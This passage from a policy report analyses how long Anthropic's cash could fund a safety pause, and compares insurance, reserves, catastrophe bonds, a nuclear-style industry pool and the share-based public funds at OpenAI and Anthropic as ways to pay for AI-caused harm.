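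Total costs are therefore about $102 billion in the first year and $148 billion in each later year. At the third-quarter rate, revenue is $68 billion a year. The table assumes that the pause begins on 1 October 2026 and that Anthropic already has the money from the listing and signs no new contracts.

| Yearly revenue | First-year shortfall | Later yearly shortfall | Runway without the listing | Runway with the listing |
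|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $68 billion | $34 billion | $80 billion | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| Halved, $34 billion | $68 billion | $114 billion | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| None | $102 billion | $148 billion | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |

Flat revenue is a reasonable guess if the developer pauses training and most customers stay. Revenue could fall by half if many customers left for better models, or if the developer withdrew its strongest model. The last row shows a complete stop to sales.

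The money might last longer than this. Some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash, and Zvi notes that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year despite a small operating loss. Fees to resellers would fall along with sales. Anthropic could also cancel its contract with SpaceX. The contract's price has risen from $1.25 billion a month in May, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, to about $3.1 billion a month. Cancelling would save up to $37 billion a year, if the reported totals include the whole contract.

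Other things would shorten the runway. Anthropic plans to use part of the money from its listing to pay taxes on employees' shares, and it has agreed to buy more capacity without a fixed dollar commitment. Lenders and suppliers could also demand better terms for themselves once they saw revenue fall.

A sensible board would act before the cash ran out. If Anthropic's directors insisted on always holding enough cash to cover the next year's $148 billion of costs, they would have to end the pause, cut costs or raise more money after about 1.7 years if revenue stayed flat, or 1.2 years if it halved.

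Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI, which does not publish full accounts as a listed company must. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams could draw on their parent companies' advertising profits for far longer, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop them from pausing.

### Whether fixed commitments make a pause less likely

Critics of the spending boom can argue that Anthropic has limited its own ability to pause. It must pay for its computing even if it stops work, it can keep paying for long only if revenue keeps growing, and revenue grows only if it keeps releasing better models. These critics can conclude that its managers will avoid a pause or end one too soon.

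Most of the payments are fixed, with the SpaceX contract as the main exception. But the contracts also make it easier to resume work after a pause. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer without contracts would save money by stopping, but it might wait more than a year for chips while its rivals continued. One that keeps its capacity can use it during the pause for safety research and to serve customers.

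Anthropic also needs to grow, but the need becomes pressing only after the first year. In the calculation, its costs from October 2027 are about $148 billion a year, more than 80% above its annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026. Cash can cover the gap for some time, but no realistic reserve would cover it until 2045.

Whether growth requires better models is harder to judge. Zvi blames the slower third quarter partly on a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with others, and he expects sales to recover with Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. Yet revenue still rose 47% that quarter. A company with unmet demand can grow for a while by serving more people with its existing models. This works best if rivals pause too, because customers then have no better model to switch to.

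The weakest step in the argument is the prediction about what managers will do. Anthropic had signed hundreds of billions of dollars of leases by June 2026, and it still disclosed a delay of more than a month to an important model. That is good evidence that large commitments don't rule out a pause, but weaker evidence about a pause that would cost a lot of money, since the delay lasted weeks and protected the company's own most valuable property. Anthropic also cited competition, not its commitments, as the reason for changing its policy in February, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the commitments contributed.

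Defenders can point to the cash as well as to the pauses. Even if Anthropic had wasted $2 billion of computing in a month, that would be less than 1% of the cash it held after the listing. The argument from fixed commitments is therefore weak for a pause of weeks or a few months. It is much stronger for a pause of two years, when managers would watch the reserve shrink by tens of billions of dollars without knowing when new revenue would arrive. As the company signs more contracts, the same cash would cover a shorter pause.

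Anthropic could make a pause easier to afford without promising to pause alone. It pays for much of its computing capacity only on delivery, so it could ask suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries during a safety pause. Suppose it delayed half of six months' payments, about $29 billion, by another six months. At 6% interest, compensating suppliers for the delay would cost about $0.9 billion. Suppliers would want more, because chips lose value while they sit unused and some suppliers have borrowed to build the data centres. Even if they charged several times that amount, Anthropic would spend far less than if it paid $29 billion for computing it had decided not to use.

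## Money to pay for harm: insurance and reserves

Cash that keeps a developer running during a pause could also compensate people harmed by its models. But a cyberattack or an accident could cause more damage than the developer can pay for. The company would go bankrupt, the victims would get only part of the compensation they were owed, and the shareholders would lose no more than they had invested. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a company cannot pay a court judgment with money it does not have. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed it under that name in 1986.

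Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The average damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's average loss is only $200 million. A safeguard that halves the chance would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year but save the developer only $100 million. If the safeguard costs $300 million a year, society gains from it but the developer loses money. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would save $500 million a year, so it would buy the safeguard.

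*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that Trout thinks any company can insure commercially. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the paper. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while many of the startups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors put in more money after a disaster. His figures for Anthropic are now out of date. He valued the company at about $60 billion, but it had $237.3 billion in cash after its listing, and a $20 billion claim would take about 8% of that.

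A larger disaster could still cost more than Anthropic can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct losses and lost output from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money. Paying that much would leave Anthropic with about $87 billion, less than the following year's costs of roughly $102 billion, and customers might already be leaving. Its shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing, but much of that value rests on future profits that a disaster could wipe out.

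### What cover developers have

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all, and could face "potentially significant uninsured losses", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

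Anthropic's contracts limit how much customers can claim from it. But the company told investors that these limits may not be enforceable or adequate when an autonomous agent causes the harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. A contract also does little to limit claims from people who never signed it, such as patients harmed when a criminal uses Claude to attack their hospital.

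Less is public about OpenAI's insurance. Criddle and Harris (2025), in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, reported for the Financial Times that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay, partly out of its own funds, to settle with authors.

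Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had considered self-insurance, setting aside its own money for claims instead of paying an insurer. One of them said the company had discussed a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. OpenAI replied that it did not have a captive and was evaluating different structures. It has not publicly announced a captive since.

Anthropic has far more cash available to pay claims than it did in 2025, but it has not said how much, if any, it reserves for that purpose. Unless the money is held in a separate trust or captive insurer, any such reserve would only be an earmark within its general funds.

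The AI boom is creating new captive insurers, but they mostly cover damage to buildings and equipment rather than harm that AI models cause to people. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes how captives are changing the market for insuring physical risks at data centres.

### Exclusions and new policies

Many businesses already have some insurance against AI losses through policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by 2025, such as false answers from chatbots. Ordinary policies offer less protection against catastrophes. They almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim.

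Insurers are starting to exclude AI by name. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These filings do not show how many customers have lost cover, and Bloomberg Law describes use of the exclusions so far as limited.

The wording of an exclusion can determine whether a claim is covered. Suppose a shop uses an AI system to schedule its cleaning, and a customer slips on a floor the system left off the schedule. If the policy excludes claims "for" harmful AI output, the shop has a good argument that it is still covered, because the claim is for a fall. If the policy instead excludes anything "arising out of" AI output, the insurer may be able to refuse payment.

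Some insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. S&P Global reports that Testudo, an insurance startup, launched a policy in early 2026 for businesses whose generative AI systems cause harm. Bloomberg Law warns that some of the new policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, so a customer that switches to a newer model may lose coverage. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Such an exclusion could apply to most advanced models, since even their developers do not fully understand them.

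Insurers mainly fear that one fault could produce thousands of claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, totaling $100 million, and will very rarely face more than 20. But if 800 customers use the same model and it develops a serious fault, the insurer could owe $8 billion. This danger is realistic because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" of this kind.

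Trout and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers, think policies worth billions of dollars could be available to businesses by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect catastrophic risks from AI developers' own models to need separate institutions.

### Why a captive moves less risk

To set up a captive, a developer creates an insurance company, provides its starting capital and obtains a licence from an insurance regulator. The developer then pays premiums to the captive, which invests the money and pays claims. The captive can also buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to cover losses above a certain size.

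Captives are useful when outside insurers refuse a risk or charge too much for it. Criddle and Harris note that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them to cover liabilities such as cyberattacks. A captive also protects money better than an ordinary subsidiary, because regulators set its minimum capital and can restrict the dividends it pays to its parent. But the parent decides how much cover to buy, and one large claim can empty a captive that has too little money.

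A captive insurer without reinsurance keeps the risk inside the group. Suppose a disaster leaves a developer with $60 billion of assets, $50 billion of unsecured debts and $100 billion of claims from victims. The table compares three ways of preparing for this, excluding premiums and legal costs.

| Preparation | Victims receive | Other creditors receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
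| $20 billion of the $60 billion is in a captive | $44.6 billion | $15.4 billion |
| An outside insurer adds $20 billion | $56.9 billion | $23.1 billion |

The captive insurer adds only $4.6 billion to what victims receive, and other creditors lose the same amount, because its $20 billion came from assets that would otherwise have been available to both groups. An outside insurer brings in new money, so both groups receive more. A captive helps victims more if the developer would otherwise have spent the $20 billion, because they would then have received only $26.7 billion without it.

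An outside insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer, because it loses its own money if it misjudges the risk, whereas a captive's managers work for the company they insure. Trout therefore argues that captives would do little to make developers safer, and that a law requiring insurance should not accept a captive that insures only its parent.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum reserves

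A government could require developers to insure themselves against harm to others, as most governments do with drivers. In the opening example, the developer could pay $20 billion of a possible $100 billion loss. If an insurer covered the other $80 billion, it would pay out $800 million a year on average. The $300 million safeguard would cut that by $400 million. If the insurer reduced its premium by the same amount, the developer would save $500 million in total, so it would have a reason to buy the safeguard.

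No insurer would sell a policy that large, but the same reasoning applies to smaller ones. It holds only if the insurer can check the safeguard. Otherwise, the developer pays the same premium with or without the safeguard, and may take less care than it would uninsured because someone else will pay for the harm. This is called moral hazard. The Institute for Law & AI lists ways for insurers to limit it, including audits, safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer practices, and refusal to pay after gross negligence.

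Trout wants to require a few frontier developers to each carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. The policies would have to omit the usual exclusions and come from an insurer with a strong credit rating. Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10% of that amount each year, but he expects few to offer much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spent on running its business in two average days in 2026. The largest developers could therefore afford the premium, but would find it harder to get an insurer to sell them the policy.

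He proposes that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk through a joint pool. He argues against a broader rule that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover but allow exclusions for catastrophes, because insurers would have little reason to study the worst risks under that rule.

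In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative to private auditors that developers choose themselves. An auditor that approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation, but an insurer must also pay claims if it insures such a model. This is an advantage as long as the policy is large enough for those claims to matter to the insurer.

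Insurance works only if victims can make the developer pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their risks. If courts rarely held developers responsible, a liability insurer would rarely have to pay and would have little reason to demand better safeguards.

Strict liability would make it easier for victims to claim, because it makes a company pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would apply this rule to frontier developers. The bill would allow class actions and give victims six years to sue after they discover an injury. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also favours strict liability, but would make the developer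 the only company victims could sue and would limit the total it could owe. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but brings back the judgment-proof problem for any damage above it.

A government could instead require a minimum reserve. The developer would put money into a trust that could pay only for harm to others, much as nuclear reactor owners save for decommissioning. No insurer would need to understand AI, and the developer could not spend the money before any harm occurred. If the developer borrowed $20 billion at 7% and the trust earned 4%, the reserve would have a moderate cost of about $600 million a year.

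Trout doubts that a reserve would make developers more careful. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because they care more about the race for market share. He is probably right about the richest developers. Still, a reserve would help victims even if it changed nobody's behaviour, as long as the company set the money aside before it ran into trouble.

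### Catastrophe bonds and an industry pool

The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes would bring in money from outside the AI and insurance industries, probably from hedge funds and other specialist investors. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a trust for three years, and the developer pays them $100 million a year on top of the interest the trust earns. If no disaster happens, the investors get their $1 billion back. If a disaster meets the definition in the contract, the trust uses their money to pay for the damage.

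The money is in the trust from the start, so it will be available even if the developer goes bankrupt. Trout notes that Alphabet has already used such bonds for earthquake cover. But a sensor can record an earthquake's strength within minutes, while investigators could take years to establish whether an AI model caused a cyberattack or an epidemic. A contract that pays quickly, based on the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, might pay for disasters that had nothing to do with AI, while one that requires proof of cause might pay too late to help the victims.

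Some supporters also hope that catastrophe bond prices would show how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues are sceptical, because developers know far more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to assess the risk, which is expensive. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, even though cyber risks are better understood than AI risks.

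Another proposal, Benjamin Gil Friedman's plan for "shared residual liability", described in Lawfare, would make the other frontier AI companies cover whatever the company at fault for a disaster could not pay. A formula would set each company's share using measures of risk such as computing power and AI revenue. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the company at fault could pay $40 billion, the others would share the remaining $60 billion. A company with 40% of their combined risk would owe $24 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares the formula to the way American banks pay for deposit insurance.

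Each developer would then have a reason to care how safely its rivals worked, but it would need a way to inspect them, and companies guard their methods. A mutual could employ inspectors who report on safety without revealing trade secrets. Trout and colleagues also expect the mutual to fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for, since competitors would benefit too.

Trout warns that a single insurer for the whole industry might save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts applying ordinary negligence law often compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry. Strict liability removes this incentive, because the insurer pays for the harm even when the developer followed common practice.

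### How American nuclear plants pay for accidents

The closest working model is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability. It combines private insurance with an industry pool. The current amounts for large reactors are:

| Part of the damage | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers, through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
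| Next $15.8 billion or so | The owners of all the reactors in the scheme | About $166 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress must decide | No fixed amount |

The NRC last adjusted the payment per reactor for inflation in 2023. The figure in the table includes a 5% surcharge, and the total assumes 95 reactors. Trout and colleagues put the industry's share at about $13 billion, which roughly matches the amount before the 2023 adjustment.

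Suppose a nuclear accident causes $3 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, and the reactor owners in the scheme pay the other $2.5 billion in equal shares of about $26 million per reactor, however safe their own plants are. No owner has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in one year, so the payments take just over a year. After a much larger accident, they would continue for more than six years.

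Owners do not have to pay into the pool before an accident, but they must show the NRC that they could pay when asked, for example with a bank's letter of credit, securities in escrow or accounts that show enough cash flow. The insurance also covers suppliers and others who might be liable, and after a serious accident the owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to work out which company was careless.

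The system has never had to cover a very large claim. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since 2011, or over $60 billion at recent exchange rates. Compensation for a similar accident in the United States would exceed the limit several times over. Congress has promised to take whatever action is needed for full compensation, but has not set money aside for it.

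An AI pool would have far fewer members than the reactor owners' pool. With five developers, each would have to pay about $3.2 billion to match the reactor owners' $15.8 billion, or $20 billion to raise $100 billion. Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic could pay the smaller sum from their cash. The larger sum would be harder to collect, because a disaster with one company's model could reduce sales and share prices across the industry.

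AI accidents would also be harder to define than nuclear ones. A reactor has an owner and a location, and instruments can detect a release of radiation. With AI, a criminal might combine models from several companies to plan an attack, and each developer could blame the others or the criminal. A pool would have to settle in advance which company counts as at fault.

### What the law requires now

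Neither of the two leading state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to prove that it could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in damage, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the fines do not go to victims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. There is no publicly known requirement for insurance or reserves in Illinois or federal law.

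The European Union's AI Act requires liability insurance from the private organisations that certify high-risk AI systems, but not from the developers of general-purpose models. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for companies that operate high-risk AI. The European Commission left this requirement out of the liability law it proposed in 2022, and withdrew that proposal in 2025. A separate directive makes companies strictly liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026. This should make it easier for injured people to win a claim, but it doesn't ensure that the company can pay.

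### Objections to compulsory cover

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but EconoFact points out that there is little reliable data on AI incidents. Trout and colleagues reply that old data would be of limited use because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. They want insurers to base prices on tests of current models instead, just as some cyber insurers have specialists try to break into a customer's systems. Such tests have the weaknesses described earlier, especially when the developer controls access to the model. Insurers would therefore get many prices wrong, but even a rough price can reward a developer for a safeguard the insurer can check. The lack of data is a better argument for requiring modest cover at first than for requiring none.

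Insurance cannot cover the worst disasters. Nobody could pay claims after human extinction, and a reserve of $20 billion would cover only 2% of $1 trillion in damage. Trout accepts this but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the largest risks when both have the same causes. The argument is plausible for stolen model weights, since better security protects against both a $5 billion attack and a much worse one. It is less convincing for dangers that appear only in far more capable models, because an insurer that will never have to pay for them has no financial reason to look for them.

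Smaller developers could find compulsory cover much harder to afford. Trout estimates that the French developer Mistral had revenue of about $30 million in 2025, so a $200 million premium would have bankrupted it. He would apply the rule only to frontier developers, and possibly reduce the amount for less active ones. That protects competition, but a smaller company might be able to build an equally dangerous model a year or two later, once the necessary computing is cheaper. Legislators could base the requirement on a model's capabilities instead of its developer's size. A small company whose model crossed a capability threshold would then need cover, perhaps through a mutual insurer that set its premium according to its sales.

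Compulsory cover could also make people feel safer than they are. A minister might point to a developer's $2 billion policy as proof that the public is protected, although the damage could be 50 times greater. Trout cites research by law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who describe insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing harm. In a 2024 paper, Trout says insurance is not a substitute for regulation. The risk of false reassurance is greatest where politicians offer insurance in exchange for weaker safety rules. A law could reduce this risk by requiring each developer to publish the limit of its cover, the exclusions and the amount it has reserved for anything above the limit.

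## Shares set aside for public purposes

The largest assets that AI developers have set aside for the public are their own shares. OpenAI's nonprofit parent held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and in October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund. Both are far larger than any insurance policy or cash reserve that a developer is known to keep for accidents.

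A company that gives away shares spends no cash. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a billion shares, worth $100 each, and issues 50 million new ones to a charitable fund. The same business is now split into 1.05 billion shares, each worth about $95. The fund holds about $4.8 billion in shares, and the other shareholders' stakes have lost the same amount in value. If the business then triples in value, so does the fund, whereas cash would have earned only interest, but if the business fails, the fund's shares are worth nothing.

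A fund that holds shares has to sell some of them before it can pay researchers or hospitals. Small amounts of a listed company's stock are easy to sell, but shares in a private company such as OpenAI are harder to sell because the company usually has to arrange or approve the sale.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the operating company, worth about $130 billion at the time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also has a 15-year warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price. The warrant brings the Foundation more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year.

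Suppose such a warrant covers 100 shares worth $10 each today, at a set price of $100. If the shares are worth $125 after 15 years, the Foundation gains $25 on each, or $2,500 in total, the value of 20 shares. At $200 it gains $10,000, the value of 50 shares, and at $99 it gets nothing. OpenAI has promised "significant" additional equity, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, complains that outsiders can't tell what that means.

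The Foundation's first tax filing since the reorganisation values its ordinary stake at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the $26.8 billion is an estimate of the value of a chance to receive more shares, which may come to nothing in 2040. The filing made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University. It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

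The stake has probably gained value since then. If the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 includes the $122 billion that investors put in, the new shares reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%, but it was still worth roughly $190 billion, not counting the warrant.

Critics say the public should have received much more. thezvi argues that the nonprofit exchanged a claim on most of the future profits of a company worth well over $500 billion for about a quarter of its shares. The Foundation's chair defended the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, the nonprofit's largest gains would have come only after investors had reached their profit caps, which could have taken many years. Shares it can sell now are more useful for existing problems. But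 if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its investors hope, the public will have given up a great deal, and the warrant may return only a small part of it.

### What the Foundation has funded

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to limit the harm from AI so that society can benefit from it. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the commitment has no time frame. At $1 billion a year, spending the full amount would take 25 years.

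The Foundation's actual giving started small. The table combines the tax filings with later announcements. The 2024 details come from Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and the 2026 total comes from IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which also draws on the New York Times.

| Year | Grants | Known amount for AI safety or resilience |
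|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million paid | $1.95 million, of which $1 million went to the AI Safety Fund's first manager and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley |
| 2025 | About $41 million awarded | Little or none; community groups received $40.5 million |
| 2026, eight months to early December | $1 billion approved, several hundred million paid | More than $130 million |

The $130 million is a minimum. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the resilience programme, gave that figure in *Resilience in the age of AI* for grants that the Foundation was still finalising in 2026, and said more would follow. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba did not say how the money would be divided among these areas. If each received a quarter, about $33 million would go to research and testing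 of AI models, more than three times the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million.

Some of the work is clearly relevant to catastrophic risk. A $17.2 million grant pays for a system that sequences genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to catch outbreaks, including engineered ones, before they spread widely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

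Other grants have little to do with safety. In April 2026 the Foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences, with Alzheimer's disease as a priority. In October it gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The nonprofits, which do not have to use AI, help people find housing or disability benefits, run arts programmes or report local news.

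Some people think the OpenAI Foundation gives far too little for its size. The $1 billion approved in 2026 is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. American tax law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but at that rate it would pay out more than $8 billion a year.

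A new charity needs time to hire people who can tell good projects from bad ones, and in March 2026 the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* set a target of at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation approved that much in about eight months, so it can evidently move faster than it planned. If OpenAI's shares keep rising, waiting could also let the same shares fund more research. That may be a sensible trade for disease research, but it is a poor one for safety work that has to be finished before more dangerous models arrive.

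### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before it listed, Anthropic announced a fund with similar assets but a very different legal form. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The 5% commitment needed shareholders' approval. The fund holds Class N shares, so it adds almost nothing to anyone's voting power.

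Anthropic chose an LLC instead of a charity because it wanted more freedom in how to give. It mentioned large donations to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations", with workers who lose out to AI as the main example. An LLC is also less closely supervised. A charity can spend only on charitable purposes, a state attorney general can take it to court, and it has to file a public tax return, which is how outsiders learned about the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. None of this applies to a company's own LLC. Anthropic plans to write and publish its own report on its public benefit work.

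Ownership of the fund also affects whether Anthropic has given anything away yet. When a wholly owned subsidiary holds its parent's shares, the group's accounts normally treat them as if the parent had never issued them. Other shareholders lose part of their claim on the business only when the fund sells shares or gives them to someone outside the group. Anthropic could therefore keep the 5% in the fund for decades without reducing its investors' claim or benefiting the public.

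In October the company postponed the details of the fund's governance, and Business Today found no rules for who could receive money and no timetable for paying it out. The fund has made no publicly known grants. Since Anthropic owns the LLC, Anthropic's board makes the final decisions on spending, unless the company restricts itself in the LLC's rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, so the board does not simply serve investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the prospectus warns shareholders that the trust's interests may differ from theirs.

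None of the fund's shares may pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This protects the public from a charity that acts as its sponsor's campaign fund. It also rules out spending on campaigns for stricter AI laws, which some safety advocates would consider one of the best uses of the money. Anthropic can still lobby with its other funds. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* notes that the company had recently given lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the government block the release of a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people.

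### What the fund is worth, and when it could grow

Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, at the listing price of $83 a share, implies roughly 18.1 billion shares, including those that employees and others have a right to receive later. Five per cent of those shares is about 904 million, worth $75 billion.

Other estimates are possible because the answer depends on the date and on which shares to count:

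- **The company's value.** At May's private valuation of $965 billion, 5% is worth $48 billion. At the $2 trillion that some reports expected before the listing, it is $100 billion.
- **Shares sold in the listing.** Anthropic issued about 1.27 billion new shares in the offering and the private placement. If the 5% refers to the number before that sale, the fund has about 840 million shares, worth $70 billion.
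- **Options and awards.** A count that leaves out shares employees have not yet received gives a smaller fund.

The board can also add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. When it announced the fund, Anthropic did not disclose the baseline or say whether there is a ceiling. The table is based on the assumptions that the baseline is the listing price, each step is a 50% rise on the one before, the board approves every addition and the number of shares stays the same.

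| Share price | Value of Anthropic | Fund's share | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 5% | $75 billion |
| $124.50 | $2.25 trillion | 7% | $158 billion |
| $186.75 | $3.38 trillion | 9% | $304 billion |

On these assumptions, the next trigger is $124.50. If Anthropic instead measures every step from the original baseline, the trigger after that is $166. If the baseline is the lower $965 billion valuation from May, the first trigger is a 50% rise to about $1.45 trillion, which Anthropic had already passed when it listed. The board could then choose to add 2%, worth $30 billion.

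A higher share price allows the board to add shares but does not require it to. Directors would be deciding whether to take $30 billion or more from other shareholders, and they could postpone that decision indefinitely. A rule that transferred the shares automatically would be a much firmer promise.

How long $75 billion would last depends on how it is spent. Elon Musk responded to the announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Split among roughly 340 million Americans, they would be worth about $220 per person. A single payment of $15,000 to each of 5 million workers who had lost their jobs would use up the whole fund. Spent on research at $1 billion a year, it would last 75 years.

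### Pledges by founders and employees

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes through the fund, its founders' pledges and its matching of employees' donations combined. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the listing price.

The founders' part is an estimated $111 billion, or 7.4% of the company. That is 80% of their holdings of about 1.67 billion shares, including options and awards, which were worth $139 billion at $83 a share. Adding the fund's 5% gives 12.4%. The other 7.6%, about $114 billion, must come mostly from employees' pledges and the shares with which Anthropic matches them.

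In a matching programme, when an employee pledges shares to charity, the company gives some as well. If Anthropic matched one for one, for example, a pledge of 1,000 shares would produce 2,000 for charity. About half of the employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Pledging also gives them votes, an extra reason to take part.

These donations may fund more AI safety work than the official fund does. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about advanced AI, and they are more likely than most donors to give to organisations that study it. They also choose separately, so applicants rejected by one donor can ask another. But staff who depend on Anthropic for their wealth may hesitate to fund its harshest critics.

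The 20% therefore combines money at very different stages of donation. A charity may already own some of the employees' shares, while a founder who has pledged 80% can still choose which charity receives the money and in what year. Business Today warns against treating the figure as cash anyone has received.

### The five tests applied

The table applies the five ring-fencing tests to each arrangement. Where the terms are not public, it gives the likeliest answer under ordinary law.

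| Test | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledges | Matched employee donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the amount fixed, and in what unit? | Shares, 26% of the company at first, plus a warrant of unpublished size | Shares, 5% of the company, and more if the board agrees | 80% of each founder's equity | The shares employees pledge and the company's match |
| Who can redirect the money? | The Foundation's directors, within its charitable purpose | Anthropic's board | Each founder | Mainly the employees |
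| Can the company reverse it? | No | Probably, unless the LLC's rules prevent it | No, but a founder probably can | Probably, for future matches |
| Can creditors reach it in insolvency? | No, but the shares might be worthless | Yes, though the shares might be worthless | Not Anthropic's creditors, but the shares might be worthless | Not once a charity has the shares |
| Who can enforce it? | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Nobody outside the company has a clear right | Probably nobody | Employees, if their agreements allow it |

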